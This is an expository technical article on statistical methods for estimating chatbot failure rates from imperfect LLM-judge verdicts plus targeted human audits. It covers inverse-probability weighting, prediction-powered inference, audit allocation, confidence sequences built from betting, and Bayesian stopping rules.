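Statisticians call the formula augmented inverse-probability weighting. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed it in 1994 for studies with missing data, and here the missing data are the labels of outputs that nobody audited. Each output i contributes

mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)

and the estimated failure rate is the average contribution over all outputs. The first term, mᵢ, is a prediction of the probability that the output is a failure, based on the judge's verdict and anything else the evaluator knows. Rᵢ is 1 if the evaluator audits the output and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is the audit probability that the evaluator has set for it, and Yᵢ is the reference label, 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else.

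The formula starts with the prediction for each output and, if the output was audited, adds the prediction's error divided by the audit probability. If the evaluator audits one in ten outputs of some kind, the formula multiplies each error found there by ten to account for the outputs that weren't audited.

The proof that this is unbiased takes one line. The audit happens with probability φ and doesn't happen with probability 1 − φ, so the average contribution of an output is

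φ[m + (Y − m)/φ] + (1 − φ)m = φm + Y − m + m − φm = Y

The prediction cancels on average, so a wrong prediction does not bias the estimate. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts that a harmless output is certain to be a failure, and audits it with a probability of 10%. Nine times in ten the output goes unaudited and contributes 1, and one time in ten it is audited and contributes 1 − 1/0.1, or −9. The average is zero, which is the correct value for a harmless output.

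The evaluator has to draw the audits at random with the stated probabilities, and the prediction for an output must not use that output's own label. Ameur and colleagues meet the second condition by cross-fitting, in which they split the outputs into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to labels from the other groups.

A bad prediction still makes the estimate noisier, because each output adds (1/φ − 1)(Y − m)² to the variance of the estimated total. The table shows the effect in the running example, where the evaluator can audit 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. The "calibrated" predictions are the true failure rates in the two groups, 15.4% for flagged outputs and 0.1% for unflagged ones.

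| Use of the 1,000 audits | Standard error of the estimated number of failures |
|---|---|
| Random audits, ignoring the judge | 315 |
| Random audits, raw verdicts as predictions | about 700 |
| Random audits, calibrated predictions | 293 |
| Audits allocated by uncertainty, calibrated predictions | 164 |

Raw verdicts do more harm than good because most flags are false, so the correction has to remove 4,950 predicted failures that never happened.

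The second row is the original form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. It uses the same formula with a single audit probability for all outputs. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. In the example the best weight is about 0.15, which gives the third row. Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, lets the audit probability vary with the judge's uncertainty, as in the last row.

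### Where to spend the audits

If the predictions are calibrated, an output's label has standard deviation σ = √(m(1 − m)), which is largest when failure has probability 1/2. The part of the variance that the evaluator can control is the sum of σᵢ²/φᵢ, and the expected number of audits is the sum of the audit probabilities φᵢ. A small increase in φᵢ reduces the variance at a rate of σᵢ²/φᵢ². If this rate is higher for one output than another, moving some audit probability from the second to the first lowers the variance without changing the expected number of audits. At the best allocation the rates are equal, so φ is proportional to σ. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work.

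In the example, σ is 0.361 for a flagged output and 0.033 for an unflagged one, so each flagged output should have about eleven times the audit probability. But there are sixteen times as many unflagged outputs. Multiplying σ by the size of each group gives 2,111 for flagged outputs and 3,067 for unflagged ones. Dividing 1,000 audits in that ratio gives about 408 flagged outputs and 592 unflagged ones, so an evaluator who audited only flagged outputs would miss the group that should get most of the audits.

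The resulting standard error of 164 is what a simple random sample would give with about 3,700 labels. The judge's verdicts are much more useful for choosing which items to label than for predicting the labels. In the earlier comparison, adding them to 1,000 random labels was equivalent to having only about 1,150.

Ameur and colleagues add limits to the rule:

φ = min{1, max{φ_min, λσ}}

Here λ sets the total number of audits, and φ_min is the minimum audit probability for every output. The evaluator doesn't know σ in advance, so they audit a random subset in a pilot wave to estimate it, then apply the rule to the rest in a second wave.

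The minimum matters most when the pilot is small. In the example, a random pilot of 200 labels has an 82% chance of finding no missed failures. If it found none and there were no minimum, an evaluator who relied on that result would set σ to zero for unflagged outputs and never audit another. The final estimate would then settle near 900 failures, the same as from labelling only flagged outputs.

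The gain from good allocation isn't always this large. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal rule. With 20,000 agent runs, the two-wave rule did no better, at 7.6% above the ideal, because learning the allocation cancelled the gain. With 500,000 runs, its variance was only 1.8% above the ideal. The gain is larger in the running example because failures are rare, so most outputs are almost certainly harmless and a small group is very uncertain.

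### When the audits find no missed failures

The standard error of 164 describes the spread of the estimate over many repetitions. A single evaluation can look quite different because any missed failure the audit finds gets a large weight.

| Output | Not audited | Audited, harmless | Audited, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.154 | −2.1 | 12.3 |
| Unflagged | 0.001 | −0.17 | 159 |

The entries are the contributions to the estimated number of failures. The 592 audits of unflagged outputs would find 0.6 missed failures on average, and 53% of the time they would find none. When they find none, the estimate is typically about 900. Finding one missed failure raises it to around 1,060, and finding two raises it to around 1,220.

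The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is least reliable when the audits find no missed failures. The estimated variance among unflagged outputs is then close to zero, and the interval runs from about 700 to 1,100. It contains the true value of 1,000 in only about 80% of such cases, and when it doesn't, it is nearly always too low.

An exact binomial bound for the unflagged outputs reflects the uncertainty more accurately. If the evaluator finds no failures in 592 audits, the judge could still have missed as many as 475, at 95% confidence. Even if the judge missed nothing, the evaluator would need to audit about 2,800 unflagged outputs to show that the judge missed fewer than 100 failures.

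Better predictions help more than extra audits here. Suppose the evaluator knew that failures were concentrated in Area A, and audited Areas B and C at a minimum rate of one output in 500. That would use 190 audits and leave 810 for the 5,000 outputs in Area A. The standard error would fall from 164 to about a fifth of that, and a missed failure would count for about 8 instead of 159. The minimum rate would still guard against the evaluator being wrong about Areas B and C, though a failure found there would count for 500.

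### When the judge is worth its cost

So far the number of audits has been fixed and the judge's verdicts have been free. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) assign a cost to both audits and verdicts and ask how to split a budget between them. They call the judge the weak rater and the source of reference labels the strong rater. The evaluator draws outputs one at a time, pays c_g for a verdict on each, and may also pay c_h for a reference label.

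Their simplest policy audits every output with the same probability:

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(Var(Y) − MSE)]

MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the label, and Var(Y) is the variance of the labels. The formula applies only if MSE is less than c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(Y). Otherwise the best policy is to label everything without using the judge. The raw verdicts in the running example fail this test because their MSE is 0.0505, about five times the label variance of 0.0099.

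The active policy audits each output with probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. It audits every output whose uncertainty is above a threshold. A one-dimensional search finds this threshold.

Suppose a label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, and the predictions in the example are calibrated. The fixed-rate policy audits 26% of outputs and costs only 6% less than labelling alone for the same precision. The active policy audits every flagged output and about 9% of the unflagged ones, and costs 69% less. Both figures are for an evaluator who already knows the error rates and a chatbot that costs nothing to run.

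In their simulations, Angelopoulos and colleagues find that the policies save the most when the judge is accurate relative to the variance of the labels, verdicts are cheap, and the judge is much more reliable on some outputs than on others. The active policy outperforms the fixed rate only if the last condition holds. Savings are also limited for yes-or-no labels, because even an evaluator who knew exactly which verdicts were wrong would have to pay for labels on those outputs.

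The real-data tests support part of this. One test estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The weak rater was a small fine-tuned model, and the strong rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each pair. To get the typical error down to 5 percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget needed with the strong rater alone. This version took its settings from comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when the evaluator had to learn the settings from 200 fully labelled examples.

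On the ordinary Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering dataset with human labels, the active policy did only slightly better than the fixed rate. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better than both, so the active policy was limited by the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty. The fixed rate is sensible when an evaluator cannot reliably tell which verdicts are doubtful.

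### Audits compared with a single correction

A correction that uses error rates borrowed from other agents can be badly biased. In Ameur and colleagues' benchmark of four partly simulated agents, its average error was 16.8 percentage points. Auditing a random sample of each agent's own runs reduced this to 2.3 points, and choosing the audits by uncertainty reduced it to 2.1. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in 93.9% of cases with random audits and 95.0% with uncertainty-based audits.

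In Ameur and colleagues' test with 48 groups of runs, separate corrections were still 7.7 points off with 4,800 calibration labels, while a random audit of 12% of the runs had an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. They don't report how many runs that 12% amounted to, so we can't tell whether the two methods used similar numbers of labels. But which runs were labeled seems to matter more than how many, because the audit covered runs that the evaluator wanted to know about and the calibration labels came from other runs.

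The benchmark doesn't test real agents with live judges, and it treats expert labels as correct. Its main result is still easy to believe, because choosing outputs at random makes an audit unbiased without any assumption about the judge.

### How many labels, and how good a judge

An evaluator planning a study can turn the variance formula around. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human labels that would give enough precision without a judge. If the judge scores N outputs and R² is the squared correlation between its predictions and the labels, the number of random labels needed is

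n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²)

With a target of n* = 200 and an R² of 0.7, 65 labels are enough if the judge scores 2,000 outputs, and 93 if it scores 400. More verdicts cannot reduce the number of labels needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

Kim also considers auditing different types of output at different rates, which makes sense because agreement between experts and language models can vary by type. One study Kim cites found weighted kappas from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. The largest saving over a uniform rate was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other. The saving fell to just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These figures assume that the labels are equally variable in both types. When failures are rare, the variability differs between types, which is why targeted audits save much more in the running example.

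The weak point of any such plan is R², which comes from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates R², the evaluator will collect too few labels, so Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb from simulations of small evaluations. A judge is worth combining with human labels if the squared correlation between its verdicts and those labels is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge makes each human label about as informative as one and a half labels without it. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no results if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

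These thresholds assume randomly sampled labels. By that standard, the example's judge, with a squared correlation of 0.13, is too poor to use, yet audits targeted using its flags are more informative than three times as many random ones. Fifteen labels are also far too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, 15 random labels would include no failures 86% of the time.

Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction when agreement is high. In simulations with no real difference to find, tests run directly on judges' rating-scale scores had the highest risk of a false finding when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. The risk returned to the intended level only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher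 agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Correcting nine standard tests with prediction-powered inference kept the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%, provided the labelled outputs were a random sample.

### Choosing among several systems

Evaluators often care more about which of several systems is best than about their exact rates. A biased judge would still rank the systems correctly if its bias were the same for each, but *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the ranking can be wrong when the bias differs between systems.

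Their proof uses two systems whose outputs each get a judge's score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first system's outputs have a true value of 0.2 when the judge gives 0 and 1.0 when it gives 1, for an average of 0.6. The second system's outputs have true values of 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the two systems swap places, the better one changes but the distribution of the judge's scores stays the same. Any method that uses only the scores must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two cases, no matter how many scores it collects.

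Averaging the labels from targeted audits can give a biased failure rate. In the running example, 408 audits of flagged outputs and 592 of unflagged ones would find about 63 failures, an unweighted rate of 6.3% when the true rate is 1%. More audits in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as biased. Dividing each label by the probability that its output was audited removes the bias, for the same reason that importance weights correct for an uneven choice of inputs.

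Ao and colleagues build this correction into an algorithm called PP-LUCB, for "prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound". It looks for the system with the highest average score:

1. Test every system once and audit each output with the minimum probability.
2. Estimate each system's average as the judge's average score plus the weighted audit correction, and put an interval around it that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops.
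3. Call the system with the highest estimate the leader, and call the rival with the highest upper limit the challenger.
4. Stop and choose the leader if its lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.
5. Otherwise test the leader and the challenger on new inputs. After seeing each judge's score, set an audit probability, record it, and decide at random whether to audit. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, test every system as well. Then return to step 2.

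If there is a single best system, the algorithm eventually stops, and the probability that it chooses wrongly is no higher than the evaluator's limit. However, the wait can be too long for this guarantee to be useful in practice. Ao and colleagues tried the algorithm on four simulated systems with success rates of 70%, 65%, 55% and 50%, and a minimum audit probability of 5%. In each of 1,000 runs, all the intervals contained the true success rates, but no run had stopped after 2,000 tests. The intervals were still 11 wide on average, even though success rates lie between 0 and 1.

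The intervals are wide because of the minimum audit probability. When it is 5%, one audited error can count twenty times, and the intervals always allow for this worst case. By the paper's formula, separating the top two systems would take tens of millions of tests. The recommendations were much better than the intervals suggest. After 2,000 tests, the recommended system was on average only 1.3 points below the best one.

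The results look much stronger in an earlier version of the paper by Ao and colleagues. In that version, PP-LUCB chose the right system for classifying support tickets in all 40 trials, with about 90% lower audit costs. In simulations, targeted auditing cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with uniform auditing. The main text of the November 2026 version doesn't repeat these figures.

That version focuses more on a different algorithm, Joint, which can test several systems on the same input and grade them all with one label. It decides whether to request the label after seeing the judge's scores and the outputs. In a simulation with three systems, this adaptive version cost 4,585 units on average, 14% less than the 5,312 units when the audit probability was fixed in advance. When the systems' results were correlated, it cost 9% less (2,287 against 2,517). The adaptive version made more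 wrong choices in the first setting, 47 against 30 in 1,000 runs, though both error rates were within the 5% limit. Testing all three systems every time cost slightly less than either version.

Joint also requires a list of candidate probability models that includes the true one. In one example where the true success probabilities differed from the listed ones by 2.5 percentage points, Joint chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs.

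Sharing labels across the systems being compared can reduce the number of labels needed far more than refining audit probabilities does. Ao and colleagues had four model-and-prompt combinations classify 385 banking queries by intent. All four gave the same answer to 338 of them, so labels for those queries couldn't affect the comparison. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels with random labelling, 28 when only disagreements were labelled, and 24 with a more adaptive rule. This works because all four answers can be graded against one correct intent. When chatbots give different replies, though, a label marking one reply as harmful can't be used to grade the others.

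### When the auditors are wrong

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the reference labels are correct. If auditors make mistakes, the estimate converges to the failure rate they would report if they labelled everything. This rate is given by the earlier equation for the judge's flagged rate, with the auditor's sensitivity and specificity in place of the judge's. When failures are rare, it is just as sensitive to false alarms. In the example, an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.995, which is very good by most standards, would report 950 real failures and 495 false ones, so the estimated rate would be 1.4% instead of 1%.

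These errors also add noise, because the audit weights magnify them. The auditor would wrongly report about three failures among the 592 unflagged outputs, and each would count as 159. This would nearly double the standard error, from 164 to about 316. Real auditors may well be less accurate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers agreed with 95% of the paid annotators' verdicts that they reviewed. If a fifth of the other 5% were false alarms, the example would have about as many false failures as real ones.

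Auditor errors that repeat the judge's are a particular concern. If auditors can see the verdict and copy it in a tenth of cases, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 1% back to 5.85%, to about 1.5%. The evaluator can reduce this risk by hiding the verdicts and mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in the same batch.

A second round of labels can correct the first in the same way that audits correct the judge. Suppose a panel of experts reviews some of the audited outputs, each with a known probability ψ. Let A be the auditor's label, Y the panel's, and S equal 1 if the panel reviews the output and 0 otherwise. The contribution becomes

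m + (R/φ)[(A − m) + (S/ψ)(Y − A)]

Averaging over the panel's random selection replaces A with Y, and the earlier proof then applies unchanged. The two probabilities multiply, so the weights become very large when both φ and ψ are low. In the example, the evaluator should send the panel every failure that an auditor reports among the unflagged outputs, since there will be few of them and each one heavily affects the estimate. The panel also needs to review a random sample of the outputs that auditors passed, or the estimate will not correct for the failures they missed.

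This formula cannot determine what the panel should count as harmful. Kim's method also takes human ratings as the standard, which Kim describes as a practical choice in fields where experts are unreliable. If two careful auditors disagree because the guideline is ambiguous, a third vote breaks the tie without resolving the ambiguity. The evaluator has to go back to the criterion, decide the case, and relabel the earlier audits affected by that decision.

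## When an adaptive evaluation may stop

The usual 95% interval for an audited failure rate assumes that the evaluator decided in advance how many outputs to test. In an adaptive evaluation, it is more natural to stop as soon as the results look conclusive. This can save many labels, but it makes the usual interval miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

### Why repeated looks break a 95% interval

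Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if its failure rate is below 5%. The evaluator collects reference labels for random outputs and computes a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 59 labels without a failure, the bound is below 5%. A chatbot that fails on exactly 5% of prompts has a chance of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, of producing 59 outputs without a failure, so an evaluator who checks the bound only once, after 59 labels, will rarely approve it by mistake.

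If the evaluator recomputes the bound after every label, the chatbot has more chances to pass, because the bound also falls below 5% after 93 labels with one failure, after 124 with two, and so on.

| Labels | Failures allowed | Chance of wrongful approval by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Any one of these looks would be safe by itself, but the evaluator stops at the first favourable one. With no limit on the number of labels, the evaluator is certain to approve this chatbot, because the observed rate will eventually fall far enough below 5% by chance.

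Ameur and colleagues simulated the problem for audited success rates. They generated 200 streams of agent runs and recomputed the interval after every run, up to 3,000. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams. Some of the misses probably came from the first few looks, when the ordinary interval is unreliable even if it is computed only once. A confidence sequence, which allows for repeated looks, contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the streams, but at the last look it was wider, on average, than the ordinary interval.

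### A bet against a proposed failure rate

A confidence sequence gives one interval after each result. If Cₜ is the interval after result t, and θ is the true failure rate, the sequence has to satisfy

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) describes "stitching" together bounds for fixed sample sizes as arguably the simplest construction. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), use bets instead.

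Their method relies on an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, its average value when the evaluator stops is at most 1, provided the decision to stop uses only the results so far. It behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game with no favourable bets. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has at most a 5% chance of getting there, since a higher chance would make the average final wealth greater than 1. In general, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) attributes this result to Ville.

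To test a proposed failure rate of 5% with an α of 5%, the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before the next label, choose a stake λ. To bet that the true rate is below 5%, λ has to be between 0 and 1/0.95.
3. Collect the label Y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(0.05 − Y).
4. Reject the proposed rate if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise return to step 2 or give up.

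With a stake of 0.8, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.04 and a failure multiplies it by 0.24. If the failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the wealth shrinks on average.

| Label | Result | Wealth multiplied by | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.24 | 0.26 |
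| 4 | Pass | 1.04 | 0.27 |

If every later output passes, the wealth reaches 20 at label 114. Without the failure, it would have reached 20 at label 77. For a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1%, the test needs about 120 labels on average.

The evaluator must fix each stake before seeing the label. Otherwise they could stake 0.8 on every pass and nothing on every failure, and the wealth would reach 20 whatever the failure rate. They can change the stake between labels. At the maximum stake, 59 passes in a row are enough, the same number as for the single look, but one failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

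To get a confidence sequence, the evaluator uses the same labels to run a separate bet against each candidate failure rate on a fine grid, and keeps the candidates whose bets have not reached a wealth of 20. The true rate could be lower or higher than the candidate, so the evaluator splits each bet's starting wealth equally between the two directions. With a stake of 0.8, excluding a failure rate of 5% then takes 95 passes in a row.

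Wealth also carries over between studies. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) points out that a second scientist can follow up an inconclusive experiment and multiply the two results. If the first evaluator stops with a wealth of 8 and the second reaches 3 on new labels, the product is 24, which is enough to reject.

### Betting on audited verdicts

If the evaluator audits only some outputs, the bet can use each output's contribution to the audited failure rate instead of its label. For a proposed rate θ₀, let

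W = m + (R/φ)(Y − m) − θ₀

As before, m is the predicted probability of failure, φ is the audit probability, and R is 1 if the evaluator audits the output and 0 otherwise. If the proposed rate is correct, W averages zero however bad the predictions are. A bet that the true rate is lower multiplies the wealth by 1 − λW, and a bet that it is higher, by 1 + λW. Ameur and colleagues average the wealth over both directions and over several stakes λ that they choose before the test begins.

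In each round, the evaluator has to fix the prediction model and the audit rule using only earlier results. The new output and the judge's verdict then determine m and φ, and the evaluator uses a random draw to decide whether to audit. The evaluator may refit the model after every label, but can't use the refitted model to score the output that received the label.

Using the same results to group the test pool and to compute an interval can make the interval miss the true value more often than it should. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a sequential method for testing language models, examines an earlier method, Cer-Eval, that reuses results in this way. In a simulation, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time at stopping, compared with 2.1% for the new method's interval.

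Audit probabilities need a positive lower bound because W contains 1/φ. Suppose the proposed rate is 5%, the lowest audit probability is 10%, and the evaluator bets 0.08 on the true rate being lower.

| Output | Prediction | W | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, not audited | 0.001 | −0.05 | 1.004 |
| Flagged, not audited | 0.154 | 0.10 | 0.992 |
| Flagged, audited with probability 50%, harmless | 0.154 | −0.20 | 1.016 |
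| Unflagged, audited with probability 10%, failure | 0.001 | 9.94 | 0.205 |

With a stake of 0.11, the last result would make the wealth negative, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Ameur and colleagues therefore keep every stake below the lowest audit probability.

A design that works well for a fixed budget can therefore work poorly for a test that may stop early. In the running example, the evaluator could get a small standard error by auditing about 16% of Area A and one output in 500 elsewhere, but the stake would then have to stay below 0.002. To reject a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 1%, the evaluator would need at least 37,000 outputs on average, including about 370 audits. Labelling random outputs without the judge would take only about 120 labels.

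The guarantee also requires that, given everything seen so far, the next output always has the same probability of failure. One frozen system meets this condition if the evaluator draws tasks independently. If the developer updates the system during the test, there is no longer a single failure rate to bet on, and the evaluator has to start a new sequence. Ameur and colleagues also exclude mixtures of systems, clusters of related tasks, and draws without replacement from a small benchmark. Comparing several systems requires stricter thresholds. With four systems and an overall error of 5%, each sequence is allowed an error of 1.25%, so a bet has to reach 80 instead of 20.

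An adaptive search violates the same condition when it moves towards inputs that are more likely to fail. The evaluator can restore a fixed target by including importance weights in W, but large weights limit the stake, just as low audit probabilities do.

### What recent methods treat as the true score

Several recent methods combine betting with predictions, but they don't all correct a judge's errors. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) starts with an e-process for costly labels and replaces most of the labels with predictions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) decides whether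 an update has made a model better, worse or about the same.

| Method | Treated as the truth | Source of predictions | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csillag and colleagues | The costly label | A model fitted to cheap data | Data costs often 100 to 1,000 times lower |
| *CELEUS* | The score it pays for, from a label, a person or a model | A smaller language model | 54% to 62% fewer scores than a standard e-process |
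| Hsu and Shekhar | The recorded correctness of each answer | Earlier models' results | No consistent saving over uniform sampling |
| Zhou and colleagues | The human label | A language-model judge | Fewer labels than every method compared |

The methods of Csillag and Zhou address judge error by correcting each prediction with a trusted label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also addresses judge error, by having several possibly biased judges score every output and people audit a random share within a long-run budget. Hsu and Shekhar assume that the recorded scores are correct. *CELEUS* corrects the smaller model's errors but treats the score it pays for as true. If that score came from the running example's judge, the interval would narrow around 5.85% instead of 1%.

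Csillag and colleagues apply the correction to the wealth multiplier itself. They calculate the multiplier as if the prediction were true, then use the labelled outputs to correct it. The labelling probability must be at least 1 − a/b to keep the wealth from going negative, where a and b are the smallest and largest multipliers. With the earlier stake of 0.8, the multipliers are 0.24 and 1.04, so the evaluator would have to label at least 77% of outputs. With a stake of 0.08, the minimum is 8%, but the wealth grows much more slowly. In one case study, they use survey answers in place of medical records to estimate how common diabetes is. The large savings they report depend on having plenty of cheap data that predict the label well, and would probably be much smaller with a judge whose flags are mostly wrong.

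*CELEUS* draws prompts from a fixed pool without replacement. After each draw, it estimates the pool's average from the known scores, predictions for the rest, and a weighted correction from the newest score. On three benchmarks, it needed 3,156 to 5,840 scores to reach a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide, while the standard e-process needed 6,889 to 15,336. But a version without predictions or targeted sampling saved 37% to 46%, so much of the gain came from better use of a finite pool. An interval 5 points wide is too coarse for a failure rate of 1%. If the pool is itself a sample from a longer stream, the interval needs a further margin, about 0.5 points on each side for a pool of 100,000 prompts.

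Hsu and Shekhar show why targeted sampling can do worse than uniform sampling. For a candidate accuracy of 50%, the stake can be as high as 0.67 under uniform sampling. If the sampling rule gives even one question a tenth of its uniform probability, the limit falls to 0.095. Their method also slows down when earlier models' results predict the new model's answers poorly. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling did better than the more elaborate rules.

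Zhou and colleagues design their sampling around this limit. They score a prompt 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. They use four bets to test whether this average is above or below each end of a tolerance range. The threshold for each bet is 2/α, or 40 for an error of 5%. Both versions stay fixed during the test, so each update gets its own evaluation.

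Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right on a prompt. Neyman allocation, which minimises variance, would rarely select this prompt. If the judge is wrong, the true score could be nearly 2 below the prediction. If the prompt were sampled at a tenth of the uniform rate, that one label would lower the estimate by almost 20, so the stake would have to be about 0.05 or less even if no such label ever appeared. The method therefore gives each prompt a sampling probability at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the prediction. When Zhou and colleagues raised the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9%, Neyman allocation used more labels, because a more confident judge leaves more prompts with very low sampling probabilities.

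By the same reasoning, the evaluator in the running example should spread audits much more evenly. When the evaluator bets that the failure rate is low, the danger is a failure that the judge missed, and almost any unflagged output could be one.

### Bayesian stopping when the model is wrong

A Bayesian evaluator updates a prior over failure rates with the test results and can stop when the posterior's 95% credible interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) justifies this with the Stopping Rule Principle, under which the reason for stopping doesn't change the posterior because the posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the data.

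A Bayesian credible bound gives a different guarantee from a confidence sequence. With a prior that makes all failure rates equally likely, the 95% credible bound falls below 5% after 58 labels without a failure. Every later stopping point in the first table also comes one label earlier. A chatbot that fails on exactly 5% of prompts would therefore still have about a 12% chance of approval within 180 labels. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over the prior, so if chatbots' failure rates followed that prior, at least 95% of those approved would have failure rates below 5%.

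*Knowing When to Stop* warns that adaptive item selection, or a model that changes during the test, may undermine the stopping decision. By contrast, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the posterior stays valid when earlier results determine which prompt to run next. Its method estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt in a fixed benchmark, so running one prompt more often doesn't distort the estimates for the others.

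Kher and colleagues' main method estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, and gives each new run to the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing the prompts in turn to approach the posterior it would reach with all the data. After an average of ten runs per prompt, testing in turn had at least three times the method's error relative to that posterior. Measured against the observed pass rates, the error from testing in turn was only 2% higher on one benchmark and 11% higher on the other, although the researchers point out that those rates are noisy too, since they are based on 20 runs per prompt.

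The posterior also depends on the statistical model being right. In another experiment, Kher and colleagues estimated the scores that two language-model judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, gave to 100 responses on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5. They wanted to count the responses that a judge would score 5 more than 75% of the time. They simulated calls to the judges by drawing scores from each judge's probabilities, so they knew the correct count.

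The Dirichlet model gives each of the five scores its own probability. The ordinal probit model assumes that each response has one hidden quality, adds bell-curve noise on every call, and uses cutoffs to turn the result into a score. With adaptive sampling and an average of 20 calls per response, the Dirichlet model's 90% intervals contained the correct number in 98% to 100% of runs. For Gemma, the probit model's intervals contained it in only 13% to 23%.

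This happened because Gemma sometimes split its scores between the two ends of the scale. Suppose it gives a response a 5 in 80% of calls and a 1 in the rest, so the response belongs in the count. A single bell curve can't put most of its probability at both ends. If the lowest and highest cutoffs are three standard deviations apart, the best-fitting curve gives a 5 only about half the time, so the probit model leaves the response out of the count. More calls reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this mistake, and adaptive sampling speeds this up by sending calls to the responses that look most uncertain.

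Adaptive sampling was not harmful in itself. For Qwen, the Dirichlet model's intervals contained the correct number 78% of the time with equal numbers of calls, and more often with adaptive sampling. An evaluator could check for the probit model's problem by comparing predicted and observed scores, especially for the responses that received the most calls.

Even the better intervals describe only how the judges score, since the experiment didn't test whether the scores were right.
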